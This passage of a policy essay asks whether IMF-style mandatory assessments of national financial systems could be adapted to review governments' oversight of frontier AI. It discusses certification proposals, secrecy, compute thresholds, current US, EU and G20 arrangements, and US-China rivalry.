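Nobody appears to have proposed copying the 2010 decision for AI, though several writers have borrowed from finance more loosely. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) suggests a Geotechnology Stability Board, named after the Financial Stability Board. Bremmer heads Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and Suleyman co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection AI. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) compares governing AI to the work of the IMF and the Bank for International Settlements, which try to spot threats to financial stability early without stifling growth. The comparison borrows the goal of financial regulation more than the IMF's method of examining one country at a time.

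The plan by Trager and colleagues is much closer to the IMF's method, although they based it on aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. It would check whether a country had put the agreed minimum standards into law and whether its regulators could enforce them. For example, a country might have to license models trained with more than a set amount of computation, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 specialized chips. A licensed data center would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

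Trade restrictions would give states a reason to seek certification. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions advanced chips. A stricter version would require every certified state to put these bans into its own law. Punishing a defector normally takes a collective effort that each country would rather leave to others, but under the stricter version punishment would be automatic unless governments acted together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could unravel quickly if a few large markets left.

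Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot punish anyone, but the American aviation regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviewed American money laundering controls in 2026. It judges countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws, and puts the weakest on a "grey" or "black" list.

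The IMF's stability assessment has no pass mark, and failing to follow its advice has no effect on trade. This makes it weaker than certification, but a suspicious government could accept it more easily. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes a range of options. Bodies that monitor jurisdictions, such as FATF and ICAO, are more intrusive than those that only set standards, and inspectors who look for large data centers and enter them would be more intrusive still.

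*Beyond Training* (2026) looks at how to govern AI systems in use, and finds the regime against money laundering a closer analogy than drug safety or aviation reporting. Criminals can move money through another country or into cryptocurrency, just as AI users can switch to a model hosted elsewhere. The paper attributes the regime's survival to international coordination, including FATF's reviews of its members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency to develop standards, monitor AI development and share its benefits. In time, companies might let the agency's auditors into their data centers to run tests.

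The IMF is largely missing from this literature. A Microsoft volume on institutional analogies for AI has chapters on ICAO, the IAEA, the European physics laboratory CERN and the United Nations climate panel. A fifth chapter covers the Bank for International Settlements, the Basel rules, the Financial Stability Board and FATF.

Both approaches face objections. Trager and colleagues argue against a central inspectorate like the IAEA, partly because it would refer violations to the UN Security Council, where great powers disagree and decisions take time. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, an essay in the IMF's magazine, complain that proposals too often resemble "paradigms for yesterday's problems", which is hard to reconcile with their own proposal for a stability board. They also argue that because private companies control AI, any agreement that leaves those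 companies out will fail. They want governments to make companies parties to international agreements, which the IMF has never done with banks.

### Examining a government and examining a model

American practice is an example of assessing a company's product, which is different from assessing a government's oversight. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can submit their most powerful models to the federal government up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The government then vets them for national security risks. Participation is voluntary (Newsday, 2026).

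Assessing a model means testing what the developer submitted, whereas assessors of the United States would ask how many developers take part, whether the agencies have enough specialists to finish in 30 days, and whether anyone can stop a release when a test goes badly. A country could do poorly on these questions even in a year when every model was harmless.

Most work on outside review concerns companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers independent assessment of safety and security practices at the leading developers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) covers checks on whether developers follow their own published rules. An assessor of states could use such audits much as an FSAP team uses the figures that banks file with supervisors. But good audits at some companies would not show that the government could deal with a company that refused to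 be audited.

Looking only at laws and staffing would be the opposite mistake. In Ireland in 2006, the worst danger was the banks' lending to property developers, which a review of the regulator's legal powers would not have found. An assessment of AI oversight would therefore need some results from model tests, just as the IMF insists on stress tests. Testing models would raise the hardest questions about skill and secrecy.

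### A duty to attach it to

The Executive Board could make assessments compulsory by an ordinary decision because every member had already promised to collaborate with the IMF and therefore to consult it. No treaty obliges both the United States and China to discuss their AI industries with an international body. Without one, an AI version of the 2010 decision would have no member states to bind, however well experts drafted it.

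One way round this would be to use the existing treaty. According to the IMF's page *Artificial Intelligence*, the Fund is already incorporating AI's effects on growth, jobs and financial stability into its surveillance. In a letter published by the FSB (2026), its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that the most immediate concern for the financial system was frontier AI's potential effect on cyber risk. According to the FSB's press release, Bailey also wants authorities to support "safe and responsible model release". An IMF team could certainly ask whether a country's banks would survive an attack by criminals using AI.

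The IMF could not extend mandatory stability assessments far into AI, because they cover financial policy, and the IMF's authority over that rests on its link to exchange rates and payments. Rules for releasing AI models are not financial policy, even if a badly handled release leads to thefts from foreign bank accounts. The risk that a model might help someone make a biological weapon has even less to do with exchange rates. Using Article IV to address that risk would probably convince reluctant governments that the skeptics of 2010 were right to worry about how far the IMF's mandate would stretch.

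Outside assessment may not require a treaty. Trager and colleagues point out that states formed the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, without one. Their own scheme needs no treaty powers either, since countries would seek certification to keep their access to markets. This pressure works best on countries that depend on others' markets. The United States and China are the largest markets and the main suppliers, so they would have the least to fear from exclusion.

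A new organization could also start small. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes one that would begin as a place to debate AI policy and take on more regulation as support grew, although it concludes that a body with binding powers would suit the problem better. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a conditional treaty, notes that developers often report voluntarily to government AI safety institutes. The FSAP also began as a voluntary practice, but the IMF could make assessments mandatory under Article IV, which already bound its members. A voluntary AI review could become routine without ever becoming compulsory, so a government that objected to it could still refuse.

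### An assessor that governments would accept

The IMF has nearly universal membership and decades of experience in sending specialists to finance ministries, but its influence is limited. The Atlantic Council observes that "traction", meaning influence on policymakers, is still a core objective of the IMF's current review of surveillance, and cites the 2026 consultation with China as an example of candid work that gets too little recognition. An IMF team would also be poorly equipped to judge whether an AI regulator can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

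The bodies with more of the relevant expertise belong to individual governments. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). China would be very unlikely to accept a British agency as a neutral judge of its AI oversight, and Britain would itself be on the list if the threshold were as low as 1 percent of the world's notable models. Staff from several such institutes could form joint teams, but their governments' rivalries would affect the teams' work.

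A new body would need a board that powerful countries trusted and that other countries did not see as serving only the powerful. The IMF handles this with weighted votes. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries that the outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, so that a country's influence would change with its capabilities. They also want seats for countries without frontier developers, which might have the strongest interest in frank reports because they would bear the harm from AI without sharing in the profits.

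Finding qualified assessors would probably be harder than funding them. Assessing the United States, China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands every year would take about 29 staff-years if each assessment took 4.1, as the IMF's mandatory assessments did. That is roughly half of what the whole FSAP program used in 2017. The best candidates, however, work for the companies that the regulators supervise and can earn far more there. The IMF manages partly by hiring former supervisors and central bankers, but there are still few retired AI regulators to hire.

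### An agreed yardstick

Bank supervisors have the Basel rules, and a stress test produces a number that assessors can compare with a legal minimum, but AI has no equivalent number. In a letter of November 29, 2026, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers want. They added that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. If that is right, an assessor could report whether a country requires safeguards but not whether they are sufficient.

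An assessor can usefully establish whether a regulator may demand information, whether developers must report serious incidents, how quickly officials hear of them and who is in charge in an emergency. None of this depends on solving the technical problem of controlling how models behave. The compulsory part of an FSAP does not include detailed grading against a code, so the IMF's rule could have worked without one. But an assessor without accepted standards must rely on judgment, and a government that dislikes the result can dismiss it as opinion.

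Numerical standards are also hard to set. In 2023 Trager and colleagues used 10<sup>24</sup> operations of training computation as an example of the level above which a model would need a license. Two years later, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, several governments had settled on thresholds around 10<sup>26</sup>, a hundred times higher. A better training method produces a more capable model from the same computation, so choosing the right figure also requires knowing how efficient the best methods are, and developers guard that information.

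States may agree more easily to tests that reveal little about how a company builds its systems. Trager and colleagues think tests for biased decisions, or for whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, would fit that description. Before the G20 meeting in Miami, the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. The IMF's assessments began in a similar way, relying heavily on codes that specialists from national authorities had negotiated among themselves.

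### Access to secrets

IMF members need not disclose the affairs of individual companies. This is a nuisance in financial assessments, but a similar rule for AI could leave very little to assess. A handful of companies develop the leading models, so almost any useful fact about a country's frontier AI is about one of them.

Governments also have better reasons for secrecy about AI than about banking. A bank's loan book is sensitive, but nobody can use it to build a better bank. Trager and colleagues expect an international AI monitor's staff to learn valuable things such as training algorithms, through their official work or by accident, and its files would attract hackers. A method that made training ten times more efficient would be very valuable to a rival company or army, and a few sentences might be enough to reveal it. The worry has some basis, since some states are believed to have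 used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets.

For these reasons, Trager and colleagues would leave the examination of companies to national regulators. The international body would assess the regulators and monitor companies directly only at a government's request, mainly in countries that lack the capacity to monitor them. Trager and colleagues also recommend the procedures that the IAEA adopted for handling intelligence reports after secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq. The agency limited access to a few staff who had to sign nondisclosure agreements, punished leaks, and allowed governments to brief its head in private. They expect such measures to help in some cases and fail in others.

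Another option would follow the example of the IMF's joint work with Canada's central bank, in which the assessors had no access to household data. The American or Chinese authorities could run tests designed by the assessor on models inside their own secure facilities and report the scores, so no outsider would handle the model. The weakness is that the assessor would have to trust the host, as the IMF had to trust the Irish lenders' own stress tests. The assessor could reduce this problem by choosing some test questions at the last minute or sending an observer, but a determined government could still run the tests on a less dangerous version of the model.

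Security agencies would be harder to deal with than companies. Trager and colleagues limit their plan to civilian AI, which excludes systems built under direct state authority for military or intelligence use. But civilian and military AI overlap, because an army can use a commercial model and the American review of new models is about national security. The framework behind that review was confidential even to American advocacy groups, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Foreign assessors would presumably have to negotiate for access.

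Companies sometimes grant access to foreign authorities. PPC Land reports that on June 1, 2026, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with the American developer Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. But a government can take access away. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes alarm among AI thinkers outside the United States after the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, another Anthropic model. A foreign assessor whose access depended on a company granting it voluntarily could suddenly lose it if the US government ordered the company to end it.

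### What exists in December 2026

None of the main arrangements now in place or under discussion puts a state's AI oversight under outside assessment.

| Arrangement | Who examines whom | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| IMF stability assessment | IMF staff examine a country's financial system and supervisors | Participation binds 47 jurisdictions, but the advice does not |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission examines companies and their models | Yes, for companies that offer models in the EU |
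| US order of June 2026 | The federal government examines companies' models | No |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by six companies examine those companies | No |
| Manchester Compact | Independent experts would check developers | Governments have not yet agreed to it |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, including against American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe.

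This comes closest to the market access that Trager and colleagues wanted to use, but the Commission applies it to companies rather than states. It can fine an American developer without assessing whether American regulators do their job. The act also excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes, and research and testing before a model reaches the market. A model that is dangerous before its release, for example because someone could steal it, may therefore fall outside the Commission's authority.

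The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary. President Trump and six companies signed it, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It sets out four layers of controls and leaves room for later federal legislation (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

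Calling this self-policing may be slightly unfair, since the auditors are outsiders, but the companies will choose and pay them. The IMF criticized much the same arrangement among Swiss banks in 2019. According to Trager and colleagues, Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared nuclear inspection to elevator inspection. He remarked that a sign saying the building's owner had checked the elevator might not have the same credibility. An outside assessment of the United States could usefully examine who checks the auditors.

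Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would be international, but it too concentrates on companies. Under its four guardrails, humans would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts could check that developers were managing the risks, and AI would serve science and medicine while staying out of the hands of bad actors. Britain hopes to agree on the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. It has put this ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it is currently asking other countries to accept safeguards that it has not yet made law at home.

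The prospects for Andy Burnham's proposed global AI deal are uncertain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker. The obstacles include American reservations and Chinese ambitions, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which relays a report by Politico. The G20 also already has a different AI text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina in September, which opens with productivity, competitiveness and reindustrialization.

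With a small change, the compact could still provide for a review of states. Its third guardrail is a promise that independent experts can check developers. If those experts could also check whether governments enforce the other guardrails, each signatory would have to show that somebody in its country receives the incident reports and acts on them.

### Five years is too long

The IMF's cycle would be too slow for AI. Bremmer and Suleyman warned in 2023 that rules might become irrelevant within months. At the recent rate, world AI computing capacity would grow about 3.6-fold during a thirteen-month assessment like Canada's. The industry would change much more in the seven years that now typically separate assessments of the largest financial powers.

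A regulator's legal powers, budget and independence change slowly, though, while estimates of risk go out of date quickly. An outside assessor could therefore examine a country's institutions every year or two and update its risk estimates for AI models much more often. For these updates, the host authority could run tests and the assessor could analyze the results at headquarters, much as Gerard Caprio suggested for the IMF between missions. A major release or a serious incident could also trigger an early review.

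Such a system would resemble ICAO's continuous monitoring of aviation more than an FSAP. Governments would lose some of the predictability that makes the IMF's rule easy to accept. A finance ministry can prepare for a mission years ahead, whereas a review after an incident would come when officials were busy and lawyers were advising silence. The IMF left vulnerability out of its criteria for listing countries partly to avoid alarming people, and an AI review triggered by an incident would almost inevitably alarm them. Fixed annual reviews, with a right to ask questions in between, might be a tolerable compromise.

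### Rivalry between the United States and China

In GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence*, Bremmer argues that the United States, China and Europe could work together on AI as they do on finance. Despite their many disagreements, they cooperate in the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board to keep markets functioning.

The comparison between finance and AI understates a difference in governments' interests. A banking collapse in China would hurt American exporters and investors, so the American government gains if Chinese banking supervision improves. But Bremmer and Suleyman themselves say that both governments want AI supremacy and want to deny it to the other. If an assessment found that Chinese developers protect their models badly, the American government might use the weakness for espionage rather than press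 China to fix it. Trager and colleagues similarly contrast AI with aviation and nuclear power, where the great powers' interests have mostly coincided.

The two governments' interests partly overlap, since both want to avoid a catastrophe and to keep dangerous models from terrorists and small hostile states. At the IMF's 2025 annual meetings, Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, urged the two countries to manage their dependence on each other through shared safety standards and reciprocal access to research, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI*. An assessment limited to stopping theft and criminal misuse would have a better chance than one that also covered the capabilities of each side's models.

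Reciprocity may be the best argument for outside assessment. American officials valued their own IMF assessment mainly because other countries had to have one too. A government that distrusts Chinese AI has even more reason to want independent specialists asking questions in Beijing. It would also have more reason to doubt the answers. The European protests over the IMF's planned visit to Russia suggest that assessors might not be able to keep working if relations get bad enough.

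Trager and colleagues suggest that like-minded countries could start among themselves and admit others later. Allies would share information more readily and agree on standards sooner. But a group without China would leave out one of the two leading AI states, and a group without China or the United States would mostly assess countries that buy AI rather than build it. It could still develop methods and train staff, so that an assessment system was ready if the two countries later decided to join.

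### Consent before compulsion

The IMF's 2010 decision mostly made mandatory the assessments that governments had already promised to undergo. This weakens the claim that a rule can make unwilling powers accept scrutiny, because almost all the evidence for that claim comes from governments that were already willing.

These states accepted mandatory assessments because the financial crisis had cost them enormous sums and embarrassed their supervisors. AI has not caused a comparable crisis. Burnham has said that AI tools seem to have enabled a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, but one attack on one ministry is a much weaker reason to admit foreign inspectors than the near-collapse of the world's banks. Waiting for something worse would be a poor plan, because a widely copied model stays available, whereas governments could at least repair the damage from the banking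 crisis with public money.

Six AI companies have promised to let outsiders check their controls, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has made a comparable promise about its own oversight. The nearest equivalent of the G20's promise in 2009 would be for its members to promise in 2027 to have their AI regulators reviewed once, by a team that includes specialists from other countries. Each government would decide whether to publish its review. A single voluntary review would not commit governments to a second, but it would give the assessors a first set of reports and show which governments were willing to answer questions about models that nobody outside the country could see.
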